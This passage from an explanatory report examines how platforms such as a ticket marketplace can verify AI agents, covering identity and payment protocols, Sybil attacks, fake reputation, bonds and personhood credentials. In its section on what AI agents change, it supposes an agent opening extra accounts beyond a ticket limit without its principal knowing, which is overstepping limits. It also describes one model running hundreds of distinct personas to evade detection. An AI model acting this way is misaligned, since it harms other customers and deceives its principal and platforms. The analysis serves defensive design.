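A2A has no standard directory of agents. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed one, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) redesigned it around internet domain names. The pricing agent's name might be `ans://v1.2.0.pricer.example`, which combines its version number with its domain.

To register, the seller sends a registration authority the agent's domain and version, and at least one address where the agent takes requests. The authority sets a test that only someone in control of the domain can pass, such as adding a particular code to its DNS records. Once the seller passes, the authority issues a certificate for that version of the agent and records the registration in a public log that nobody can alter without being detected. The seller also needs an ordinary web certificate for the domain.

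Anyone who wants to check the agent can choose among three levels:

- Bronze relies on the certificates.
- Silver also compares them with a record in the domain's DNS settings.
- Gold adds a check of the public log.

A higher level gives more confidence that the agent belongs to the registered domain. It adds nothing about the honesty of the domain's owner.

Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it, so the payment agent can't tell which domain is genuine. But the minimum ANS registration has the same weakness, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and could register an agent there. To tell the two apart, the payment agent would need one of ANS's optional extras, such as a certificate whose issuer has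 checked the organisation's legal identity.

Operators must also register a new version each time they change the software. The log proves which version the operator declared and when, but not what the agent is running. A monitoring service compares live records with the log and publishes any discrepancies, though it can't revoke a certificate. If the registration authority detects that somebody else has taken over the domain, it must revoke the earlier registration.

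GoDaddy, which sells domain names, launched an early version of its ANS service in November 2025, according to *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* (Huang, 2025). Every agent in its registry gets an "ANS-verified" badge, as My Startup World's *GoDaddy starts ANS Registry for AI agents* explains, but GoDaddy confirms the organisation only for agents with extended verification, so the badge alone does not prove a company's identity to a marketplace. ANS v2 is an independent draft, not an approved internet standard, with an expiry date of 15 October 2026.

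Courtney and colleagues leave checks on conduct to other services. They expect auditors to provide evidence of how well a company manages its agents, and scoring services to track disputes and completed transactions. An ANS "Trust Card" can refer to an audit, which partly answers the complaint about Agent Cards. The marketplace would still need to read the audit and check whether it covered this agent.

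A permanent public name also makes an agent easy to follow from site to site. *AEP Platform Hosted Identity* (Kavian, 2026) applies per-site pseudonyms to agents by having a hosting company give each agent a different identifier for every service it visits. Each service could check the agent's signed statement itself, and no statement would be valid for more than five minutes. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) addresses the same concern for A2A with cards that reveal only selected details.

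### Registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its three registries as identity, reputation and validation. An operator registers an agent through a program on the blockchain, which creates a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent. Customers can leave feedback in the reputation registry. Outside checkers can record test results in the validation registry, for example after repeating the agent's work or examining an attestation report.

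No company has to approve the registration, and every platform can read the same entries. On first contact, the marketplace can verify that the agent controls the blockchain account in its entry, but not that the operator's description in the file is accurate. The token is also transferable, so a seller with good reviews could sell the agent's identity along with its reputation.

Unlike an Agent Card, the reputation and validation registries hold evidence from other people. The marketplace must decide whose evidence counts, since a reviewer may be fake and a checker may be careless or work for the operator. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a blockchain can preserve records but can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its tool use is safe.

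Adoption is hard to judge. When Xia and colleagues surveyed the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents, only two were final. But developers often use standards before they are final, and PAN Network is one of the few projects in their survey that explicitly implement ERC-8004.

### Payment protocols and signed mandates

In the system that Google Cloud and PayPal are building, shopping and merchant agents use A2A to discuss products, prices and delivery. A2A doesn't handle payment, so the system uses Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, to authorise payment. AP2's main component is the mandate, a signed statement of what a customer has approved. A mandate resembles a delegation token, but the customer signs it, so the marketplace doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what the customer wants.

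The original design has three kinds of mandate:

- An intent mandate sets the terms on which an agent may buy while the customer is away.
- A cart mandate records the exact goods and price when the customer is there to approve them. The merchant signs the cart first, and the customer then signs it too.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

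Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, focuses on recognising the agent. Visa vets agents and makes their public keys available to merchants. An approved agent signs its web requests using the same method as Web Bot Auth and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. It can also pass on information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. The marketplace has to trust Visa's vetting but doesn't need its own relationship with the agent's operator.

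Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025. Mastercard registers agents before they can use the service, and replaces the customer's card number with an "agentic token" for a particular agent. A stolen token should be useless to another agent. The bank can also see that an agent made the purchase, which it could not do if the customer typed a card number into a chat.

OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 so that people could buy from merchants inside ChatGPT. The merchant provides a checkout that the agent can operate, and the agent sends a payment token that works only with that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The merchant makes the sale under its own name, so it handles refunds and can decline an order. It knows which AI company is contacting it because the two set up the connection beforehand. An agent without such a connection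 can read the published protocol but can't use the merchant's checkout.

### One purchase, from instruction to merchant check

Suppose a customer tells the well-known company's shopping agent to buy two seats together for a concert, for no more than $200, and then goes to work. With AP2, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent turns the instruction into an intent mandate. The customer reads it on a phone and signs it with a key that the phone protects.
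2. The agent sends the mandate to the marketplace and asks for seats.
3. The marketplace offers two seats for $184 in total and signs the offer.
4. The agent accepts and obtains a payment token from the customer's wallet provider.
5. The marketplace checks the mandate against the order.
6. The bank receives the payment mandate and approves the charge. The marketplace issues the tickets and keeps the signed records.

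In simplified form, with field names chosen for this example, the intent mandate might contain:

```
{
  "customer": "customer_456",
  "agent": "shopper.example",
  "request": "Two seats together for event 4127",
  "max_total_usd": 200,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z",
  "customer_signature": "..."
}
```

In step 5, the marketplace first verifies the customer's signature. To do this, it needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the customer, such as a statement from a wallet provider it trusts. It then checks the agent, the expiry time and the order against the signed terms, as it would with a delegation token, and counts fees and any earlier purchases towards the $200 limit. If anything is unclear, it can ask the customer to come back and approve the exact seats.

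These checks can't show whether the agent wrote down the instruction correctly. If the customer asked for seats near the stage and the agent left that out, the mandate will still be valid for two seats at the back. The customer's best chance to notice the omission is in step 1, so the wording on the phone's screen matters as much as the signature.

### Who bears the loss

The mandate is evidence about what the customer approved. The law and the card networks' rules still determine who pays when a purchase goes wrong, and the outcome depends on how it went wrong.

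If a thief forges a mandate without the customer's key, the signature check will fail. A marketplace that skips the check and sells the tickets will probably bear the loss. In the United States, cardholders are liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit-card use, and many banks waive even that. Under the card networks' usual rules, the bank can then recover the money from an online merchant.

If the thief instead steals the customer's unlocked phone and signs a mandate on it, every signature will be valid. The customer still didn't authorise the purchase, so the same $50 limit applies, and the bank and the marketplace are left to dispute the rest of the loss. With existing online card payments, the loss often shifts to the bank if the merchant used an approved method of authenticating the customer. A signed mandate gives the marketplace this protection only if the network's rules count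 it as an approved method.

An agent with a genuine mandate might still buy seats for $240. The marketplace could see the $200 limit, so it would be in a weak position if the customer disputed the charge, though the customer wouldn't be certain to win. US law doesn't count a purchase as unauthorised if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to believe the buyer had permission. Apparent authority is hard to argue for a $240 order when the $200 limit was visible. It would be easier to argue if the customer had given the agent a card number and mentioned the limit only in a private chat.

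If the agent stays within its mandate but buys two terrible seats for $190, the bank will probably treat the purchase as authorised. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the agent's operator under its terms of service. No liability framework is specific to autonomous agents, so general contract and consumer law would apply to the claim. The marketplace keeps the money unless its refund policy or a local law requires a refund.

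### What each protocol leaves to the platform

The payment rows describe the designs as their companies introduced them in 2025.

| Protocol | Who issues the identity | Checked on first contact | Only self-declared | Left to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | The operator writes the card; the platform chooses whose credentials to accept from callers | The caller's credential; the card's signature, if there is one | Skills and the operator's name | How strangers get credentials, and what they may do |
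| MCP | The operator, through a file on its website | The file's address and format, the return address and the customer's login | The agent's name and logo | Which domains to trust, and access to each tool |
| ANS | A registration authority | Control of the domain; the log as well at the gold level | The software version and abilities | Whether to trust the domain's owner |
| ERC-8004 | A program on the blockchain, for anyone who registers | Control of the blockchain account | The agent's description | Which reviewers and checkers to believe |
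| AP2 | Wallet providers and others who vouch for keys | Signatures on the mandates and the terms of the order | The agent's wording of the request, until the customer signs it | Whose keys to trust, and whether to sell |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, after vetting | The agent's signature against its published key | Whether the agent is browsing or paying | Whether to serve an approved agent |
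| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard, after registration | The agent's payment token | That the order matches the customer's wishes | Whether to accept the order |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The AI company and the payment provider | The connection's credentials and the token's limits | That the order matches the customer's wishes | Whether to accept the order |

### Whether open protocols make admission automatic

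Adopting the right protocols can automate part of admission, but not all of it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes agents that read each other's cards and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". With MCP, an operator can publish one file and approach thousands of servers without registering with each of them. Before such protocols, developers often had to write custom software for every pair of systems.

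The protocols only automate how agents present evidence. A2A's specification calls authorisation logic "implementation-specific", and MCP makes rules about trusted domains optional. ANS confirms who controls a domain but doesn't assess the agent's conduct. In the payment protocols, a valid mandate or token shows that an agent may spend a customer's money, but it doesn't oblige the marketplace to sell.

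A marketplace could automate its own decision with a rule that lets any agent with a valid MCP file search for tickets but lets only agents that Visa has approved buy them. The rule would run without human involvement, but someone at the marketplace would have to choose it and change it if it let in the wrong agents. For instance, the marketplace might trust Visa's approval as a check against payment fraud but still not know whether an agent tends to reserve forty seats and abandon them.

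If the marketplace doesn't restrict domains, any operator with a website can automatically get its agent as far as MCP's consent page. The customer then decides whether to admit the agent, knowing little about it except a name that the operator chose.

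## The Sybil problem: one operator behind many agents

Agent protocols check one agent at a time. If each of the 500 newcomers at the ticket marketplace published a valid file about itself, all 500 would pass, and the marketplace still wouldn't know whether they worked for 500 fans or for one reseller. A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several separate ones, exploits this gap.

### What counts as a Sybil attack

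In a Sybil attack, one operator invents many identities, whereas an impersonator uses the identity of a real person or company. Signatures help against impersonation, but not against a reseller who makes a valid key for each of 500 invented identities.

Collusion involves separate parties, who have to find one another, coordinate and share the profit. One bidder using several names doesn't have to do this. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, treat such bidding as a very restricted kind of collusion, but one that is easier to carry out online because getting another email address takes little effort. The two also need different defences, because an auction that no group of separate bidders can manipulate may still be vulnerable to one bidder with several names, and the reverse is also possible.

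An operator can have legitimate reasons to run many agents. A shopping company may run thousands at once because it has thousands of customers, and a seller may openly use ten pricing agents for ten kinds of ticket. The seller commits a Sybil attack if it presents those ten agents as ten competing sellers, so that buyers think they are seeing a market price.

### Why a platform can't rule out false identities

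*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gave the attack its name. If nobody the marketplace trusts can confirm that each identity belongs to a different party, the marketplace can test newcomers itself or rely on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur proved that both methods let false identities through except under unrealistic conditions.

Two newcomers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, the marketplace could send each newcomer a random number and ask for characters to add to it so that the hash of the resulting text ends in a certain number of zeros. The newcomer has to find these characters by trial and error, but the marketplace can check them almost instantly.

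This works only if everybody has similar resources. Let *R* be the attacker's computing power and *r* that of the weakest honest participant. The attacker can then present this many identities:

*ρ* = *R* / *r*

If an honest fan's old phone needs ten seconds to solve a puzzle, a reseller with 500 times as much computing power can solve 500 in the same time. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because the marketplace would also have to give the phone more time.

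The tests must also happen simultaneously. If newcomers arrive one after another, the reseller can use the same machine to solve a puzzle for each name in turn, so even a single old phone could eventually register any number of identities. A marketplace that is open all day can't test everyone at once. Douceur considered a partial workaround in which each participant stores a large amount of random data and the platform keeps asking for pieces of it. But the data would have to fill most of a participant's storage, leaving little room for anything else.

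Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the marketplace admits any agent that ten established agents vouch for. Once a reseller has ten identities admitted, they can vouch for as many more as the reseller likes. Even an attacker with few resources can get many identities admitted if the established agents test newcomers at different times. The attacker passes the tests of ten agents under one name, then approaches the next ten under another. With 1,000 honest agents, the attacker can gain 100 identities this way.

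In Douceur's model, every message arrives and nobody can overload the network, so defense is, if anything, harder under real conditions.

The marketplace controls its own accounts, but it isn't the central authority Douceur had in mind, because it doesn't know who operates them. It can rely on an organisation that does, such as a bank or a phone company. Douceur pointed out that systems often do this without acknowledging it. For instance, a system that identifies computers by their IP addresses depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and its defences can weaken if those organisations change how they allocate them. Similarly, a marketplace that allows one account per phone number depends on how easily people can get another number.

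The result is about ruling out false identities, a stricter aim than limiting their number. The puzzle would still stop the reseller from presenting 5,000 identities at once. Bonds, which make identities more expensive, and personhood credentials, which bring in an authority, can also reduce the number.

### False names in an auction

Suppose the marketplace auctions two neighbouring seats. A reseller values each seat at $6 and both at $12. A couple wants only the pair and values it at $8. The marketplace uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which gives the seats to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss that the winner's presence causes to the others:

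payment = (the most value the others could get without this bidder) − (the value the others get with this bidder)

If the reseller uses one name, it wins both seats because its $12 is more than the couple's $8. The couple gets nothing but would have got $8 of value without the reseller, so the reseller pays the $8 difference.

Now the reseller bids as two people, Ann and Bob. Ann offers $6 for the left seat and Bob offers $6 for the right seat. They win because their combined $12 is still more than the couple's $8. The marketplace calculates their bills separately:

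- Without Ann, the best choice would be to give the couple both seats, worth $8. With Ann there, the others get $6 of value, all of it Bob's. Ann pays 8 − 6 = $2.
- Without Bob, the couple would again get $8. With Bob there, the others get Ann's $6. Bob pays 8 − 6 = $2.

The reseller gets the same two seats for $4 instead of $8 because the marketplace counts each false name's seat as a benefit to somebody else, which lowers the other name's bill. The saving was smaller in Yokoo and colleagues' example, where each good was valued at 7 and the rival bid was 12. There, the payment fell from 12 to 10.

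False names can also give the seats to the wrong bidder. If the reseller valued each seat at only $3, an honest bid of $6 for the pair would lose to the couple. But the reseller could still bid $6 as Ann and $6 as Bob, win both seats for $4 in total, and come out $2 ahead.

Changing the payment rule doesn't solve this in general. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always give them to the bidders who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name every bidder's best strategy. The same figures illustrate the proof:

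1. Suppose such an auction existed, and Ann and Bob were really separate people. They should win. Ann would still win with a bid just above $2, because Bob's $6 would bring the total above $8. The auction therefore can't charge her more than about $2, or she would do better to bid dishonestly low. The same applies to Bob.
2. A reseller who posed as both would pay at most about $4. To remove the reason for posing, the auction must charge no more than that to a reseller who bids $6 for each seat under one name.
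3. But somebody who values the seats at only $3 each could then claim to value them at $6 each and get both for about $4. Lying would pay, and the couple would again lose seats that they valued more.

Under the VCG rule, a buyer gains nothing by bidding under false names if the tickets are identical and no buyer values an extra ticket more than the previous one. Standing tickets for a concert might meet this condition, at least for people who would be happy to go alone. Neighbouring seats often don't, because many buyers want two seats together or none.

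### Fake feedback in agent registries

A platform that can't verify who runs an agent may look at its reputation instead. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, lets anyone read and write feedback about an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May, a total of more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records.

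The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but it can only compare account addresses. The owner can open a second account and leave the review from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated behaviour among reviewers and flagged most of them as Sybils on all three blockchains:

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents whose scores they affected | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
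|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

These flags are inferences, since nobody has a list of the accounts' true owners. Separate people who used the same app might look coordinated, and a careful operator might go unnoticed. The cost figures don't depend on the flags, however. On two of the blockchains, a reputation costs a fraction of a cent, which does little to discourage an attacker.

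Most of the feedback also lacks supporting evidence. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, cites a further finding by Xiong and colleagues that more than 98% of the records contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. It also cites their finding that, where agents received ordinary ratings and a platform trusted those scoring at least 90, a single top rating could move the median agent past that threshold.

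ERC-8004's separate registry for independent checks might eventually provide better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. For now, a marketplace that admitted pricing agents by their ERC-8004 scores would mostly admit agents whose operators had written reviews for them.

### Why a better formula may not be enough

The marketplace could try a better formula for reputation, such as one that gives more weight to reviewers who have good reputations themselves. A theorem that Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman published in 2005 limits what such formulas can achieve. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises the result: no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil attacks, but some asymmetric ones are.

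A reputation function turns a network of ratings into a score for each account. In the definition Traupman uses, the function is symmetric if relabeling the accounts doesn't change the scores. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of who rated whom and gives no account a special role, so it cannot distinguish a real network from a copy.

An attacker could create one fake account for every real account on the marketplace and copy every rating. If a real buyer gave a real seller five stars, the matching fake buyer would give the matching fake seller five stars. The fake version of the most trusted seller would then have exactly the same pattern of ratings as the real one, so a symmetric function must give both the same score, even though no real customer has ever dealt with the fake seller.

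An attacker may not need a complete copy. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can prevent an attacker from improving its rank, even if the attacker can add only one extra account. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric, so it has this weakness.

A measure can avoid the theorem's result by starting from an account that the user already trusts. The copied network then has no effect unless somebody in the trusted part links to it. One such measure, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe whose width represents the amount of trust. An account's score is the amount of water that could reach it from the trusted account. An attacker can add any number of fake accounts and wide pipes on its own side, but all the water must still come through pipes from honest accounts.

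According to Loiseau, false identities can't raise an attacker's own score under maximum flow, but they can still improve its place in the ranking. Since the attacker's score can't rise, this happens when a competitor's score falls. PathRank, which scores accounts by their distance from the trusted starting point, prevents attackers from using false identities to improve either their score or their ranking.

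All such measures also depend on honest users being careful about whom they trust. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that several older defences for social networks assume few links between honest and fake accounts, and that some of these defences fail against attacks at the edge of the network.

### A test on agents' payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services within ordinary web requests. The study used data on 66 million payments from March to August 2026, with a median value of one cent. To rate an unfamiliar service, its method starts with services the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at what else those customers have paid for.

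Suppose a shopping agent has paid $4 to a seating-plan service, and an attacker wants to promote a fake service that claims to verify tickets. The attacker can create 100 fake customers and have each pay the fake service $1,000. This costs only transaction fees, because the money goes back to the attacker. But the fake customers don't affect the fake service's rating until they also pay the seating-plan service, and the attacker can't get that money back. If they spend $3 there in total, the rating can't exceed 3, however many customers the attacker invents. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any service the buyer already uses.

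To test the method, Ramji and colleagues took 813 buyers who later tried a new service. They measured how often each rating method put that service first in the buyer's list, and how much an attacker would have to spend to push a fake service up the lists of all 813:

| Rating method | Next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a service's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
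| Add up spending by customers who share a service with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Count customers who share a service with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best flow method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The flow method predicted choices almost as well as the best simple count, and faking a first-place ranking cost 23 times as much. Counting all customers made cheating expensive only at the very top, where an attacker would need almost 13 million fake payments to overtake the most popular service.

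Even so, $8,259 is just 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. An attacker could fool only the largest buyer for $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. These costs might deter someone from promoting a fake service that earns a cent per request, but not someone who hopes to sell thousands of dollars' worth of fake concert tickets.

The method also can't help a buyer with no payment history, and it can't rate a new service, such as the honest but unknown seller's pricing agent, until a connected customer has paid for it. The researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described a more general version of this problem. If anyone can discard a bad reputation and start again, people have good reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

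### Quotas and votes

A limit of four tickets per account is supposed to spread tickets among fans. For an operator with *k* accounts and a limit of *L* per account, the real limit is:

*k* × *L*

With 500 accounts, the reseller can buy 2,000 tickets without exceeding the limit of four on any account. If the marketplace lowers the limit to two, the reseller needs 500 more accounts to buy the same number, and a family of four can no longer book together on one account. The same arithmetic applies to free trials and limits on each agent's requests.

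A lottery for the right to buy fails in the same way. If the reseller and 1,500 fans each entered once, the reseller would have about a 0.07% chance in each draw. With 500 of the 2,000 entries, it has a 25% chance and can expect to win a quarter of the tickets.

Votes give false identities influence over other people. If the marketplace hides any listing after 50 complaints, a reseller with 500 agents can remove ten rivals' listings, even if each agent may complain only once. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that collects votes through a network of trust between users. An attacker's false votes can't exceed the number of links from honest users to the attacker's accounts, so making more accounts doesn't raise that limit. Marketplaces seldom have such a network, because most of their customers have never met.

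On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents could post, comment, vote and earn a score called karma, agents far outnumbered their human owners. In early 2026, the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that an unprotected database Wiz found listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program.

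The figure of 17,000 owners may be too high, since one person could have registered as several owners. The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had thousands. Owning 88 agents didn't break any rule that Wiz describes, and Wiz suggests that the ratio reflects how new such networks are. The ratio would matter if a reader mistook votes from one owner's 88 agents for the opinions of 88 independent agents.

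Moltbook also couldn't tell whether an account was AI "or just a human with a script", according to Gal Nagli of Wiz (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Its database exposed every agent's secret key, so an outsider could have impersonated any of them. Limiting each person to one agent would have prevented the inflated count but not this impersonation.

### What AI agents change

People created fake accounts long before AI agents existed. Using them convincingly was the difficult part. Someone with 500 accounts had to write 500 believable reviews and answer messages, or pay other people to do it. Simple programs could handle the volume, but they tended to repeat themselves, which made them easier to catch.

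An operator can now use one model to run 500 accounts, each with its own instructions. One account might write short, irritable reviews, another might make spelling mistakes, and a third might ask polite questions about wheelchair access. Each can stay consistent by remembering its earlier conversations. A filter that looks for copied phrases would find little, and a model fingerprint wouldn't reveal that the accounts share an owner.

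The agents can also work all day, so the operator can prepare them long before an attack. They might spend months making small purchases, leaving reasonable feedback and replying promptly to sellers. A platform that trusts older accounts more than new ones would then trust these too. It could still make the attack more expensive by giving weight only to completed purchases, as long as the operator couldn't buy from itself.

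Bulk registration is already common on Ethereum, where Xiong and colleagues found that 2.6% of registration transactions created 48.3% of the agents, with as many as 182 in a single transaction. Many entries were placeholders, and only 3% of the agents there had a valid registration file and a working address. BNB Smart Chain had almost no bulk registration, and ownership appeared much more even, with the top 1% of accounts holding 12.1% of agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. But these figures measure ownership by account, so one operator who registers 100 agents from 100 accounts would appear as 100 owners with one agent each.

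An attack might happen without the operator planning it. Reid and colleagues include self-replicating agent populations among the failures that concern them. For example, an agent told to get good seats by any means could open extra accounts when it reaches the ticket limit. Its principal might not know about the accounts, but the effect on other fans would be the same.

Some parts of a false identity are still expensive, even with agents. The reseller's 500 accounts need ways to pay and somewhere to receive the tickets, so they may share a bank card, a delivery address or a source of funds. The marketplace can look for these links, but honest customers share details too. A family may use one card, and thousands of unrelated customers may reach the site through one company's servers. If the marketplace treats every shared detail as proof of a single owner, it will count these customers as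 one and apply a single four-ticket limit to the whole group.

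## Ways to limit false identities

A platform can discourage false identities but can't eliminate them. It can require money or other resources for each identity, ask for evidence that each one belongs to a different person, give newcomers fewer privileges than established users, or study the links between accounts. All of these methods also burden honest newcomers.

### Entry fees and puzzles

Suppose each extra account on the ticket marketplace earns a reseller $40, or $10 on each of the four tickets that the account may buy. If the marketplace charged $40 to open an account, the reseller would gain nothing by opening more. But every fan would pay $40 too, and a fan who wants one cheap ticket would probably leave. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that such charges fall hardest on people with low incomes and still don't stop the most profitable abuse.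 Even a small fee can be large compared with an agent's purchases. The median purchase in the payment data that Ramji and colleagues collected was one cent, so a $2 fee would equal 200 typical purchases.

A computational puzzle works like a fee, except that the newcomer spends computing time instead of paying someone. Computing time is cheap. Jin and colleagues priced an ordinary machine for running OpenClaw at $0.0104 an hour. At that rate, a puzzle would have to occupy the machine for about eight days to cost an honest newcomer $2. A reseller with more efficient hardware would pay less for the same puzzle. Puzzles can slow a burst of registrations, but they are a poor way to make each identity expensive.

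Ramji and colleagues also point out that deposits, puzzles and credentials require both sides to agree on a method before they trade. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar site may not have what the site requires.

### The market price of a fake account

Many platforms already charge newcomers a small price indirectly, by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in the journal Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of such verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 500:

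| Country | Price of one verification | Price of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,465 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,620 |
| United States | $0.26 | $130 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $50 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $40 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Prices also respond to demand. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram.

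When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms block virtual numbers but can't easily tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Even if a reseller had to pay for every failure, a 21% success rate would raise the average US price only from $0.26 to about $1.24 per working account.

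These figures cover only phone verification, and a ticket account also needs a payment method. But they suggest that a phone check would hardly affect a reseller who earns $40 per account. The marketplace could accept only numbers from countries where verification is expensive, but this would turn away honest customers with numbers from other countries.

### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that a newcomer gets back after a set period, unless the marketplace proves misconduct. It can therefore cost dishonest operators much more than honest ones. To see how large it has to be, let *g* be what one extra identity earns its operator, *c* the cost of entry, *b* the bond, and *p* the chance that the marketplace catches the identity. Assume that the operator keeps its earnings even when caught, perhaps because it has already resold the tickets. Then:

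expected profit = *g* − *c* − *p* × *b*

The operator has no financial reason to add the identity if this is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition:

*c* + *p* × *b* ≥ *g*

With *g* = $40, *c* = $2 and a 50% chance of being caught, the bond must be at least (40 − 2) / 0.5 = $76.

An honest fan gets the $76 back unless the marketplace makes a mistake. If it wrongly accuses 1% of honest fans, their average loss is $0.76, although 99 in 100 lose nothing and one loses the whole $76. Everyone also needs $76 to spare, so a bond can exclude some of the people a fee would exclude.

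The bond has to rise steeply if false identities are hard to catch. At a 10% chance of detection, it would be $380, and the honest fan's expected loss would be $3.80. Some operators are making detection harder by using AI to give each account its own habits. A stricter detector might help, but it can also accuse more innocent people. If it caught 80% of false identities and wrongly accused 5% of honest entrants, the bond would fall to $47.50, and the honest fan's expected loss would be $2.38.

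The marketplace must hold the money long enough to discover misconduct, or the reseller could reuse the same $76 for one account after another. It also shouldn't keep forfeited bonds without outside review, because it would then profit from false accusations.

Bonds are easier to apply to agents than most other defences. A company, a fan or an anonymous developer can deposit money on an agent's behalf, and the marketplace doesn't need to know who did. Xia and colleagues think lower-risk assistive agents may operate acceptably with weaker forms of trust, such as bonds and reputation.

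### When gains rise faster than costs

The deterrence condition considers one identity at a time, but an operator cares about the total. For *n* identities that together earn *G*(*n*), the marketplace needs:

*n* × (*c* + *p* × *b*) ≥ *G*(*n*)

This follows from the simpler rule only if each identity adds no more than *g*. A reseller with a few tickets has to match other sellers' prices, whereas a reseller with most of the good seats can raise them. Suppose the total gain is 0.2 × *n*² dollars, and the fee and bond together still cost the reseller an average of $40 per account:

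| False accounts | Expected cost | Gain | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,000 | $500 | −$1,500 |
| 200 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| 500 | $20,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |

A marketplace that set its bond by studying small resellers would deter them and still leave the largest attack profitable.

Votes can make the benefit of extra accounts jump even more sharply. If the marketplace hides a listing after 50 accounts complain, the complaints have no effect until the 50th. A reseller who would gain $5,000 from removing a rival's listing would therefore be willing to spend $2,000 on 50 accounts.

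*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), which analyses false identities in markets for combinations of goods, recommends making these identities cost more than anyone could gain from manipulation. The marketplace might try charging more for each additional account, but it would have to know which accounts belonged to the same reseller. Reducing the gain may be easier. For example, an employee could review a listing after 50 complaints, so that complaints alone never remove it.

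### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to connect that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

In a design that they sketch, a fan could use a credential at the marketplace as follows:

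1. The fan gives the issuer evidence that is hard to obtain twice, such as a passport or a scan of an iris. The issuer checks that this person doesn't already have a credential.
2. The fan's phone makes a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. When the fan opens an account, the phone proves to the marketplace that it holds the private key for some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the marketplace doesn't learn which key it is.
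4. The phone also computes a code, *F*(credential, name of the site), and sends it to the marketplace.
5. The marketplace stores the code and refuses to open a second account with the same one.

Like Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, the code is different at every site, but the holder's own device produces it. The code also makes a ban harder to escape, because a banned fan can get a new email address in a minute but the credential will still produce the same code.

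Privacy makes lost credentials difficult to replace. An issuer can record that somebody has used a particular passport without recording which key that person received. If that person then loses the phone holding the key, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel. If it issued a new credential anyway, people could collect several by pretending to lose them. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial solution, since a lost or stolen credential would soon stop working and its owner could get a new one at the usual renewal time.

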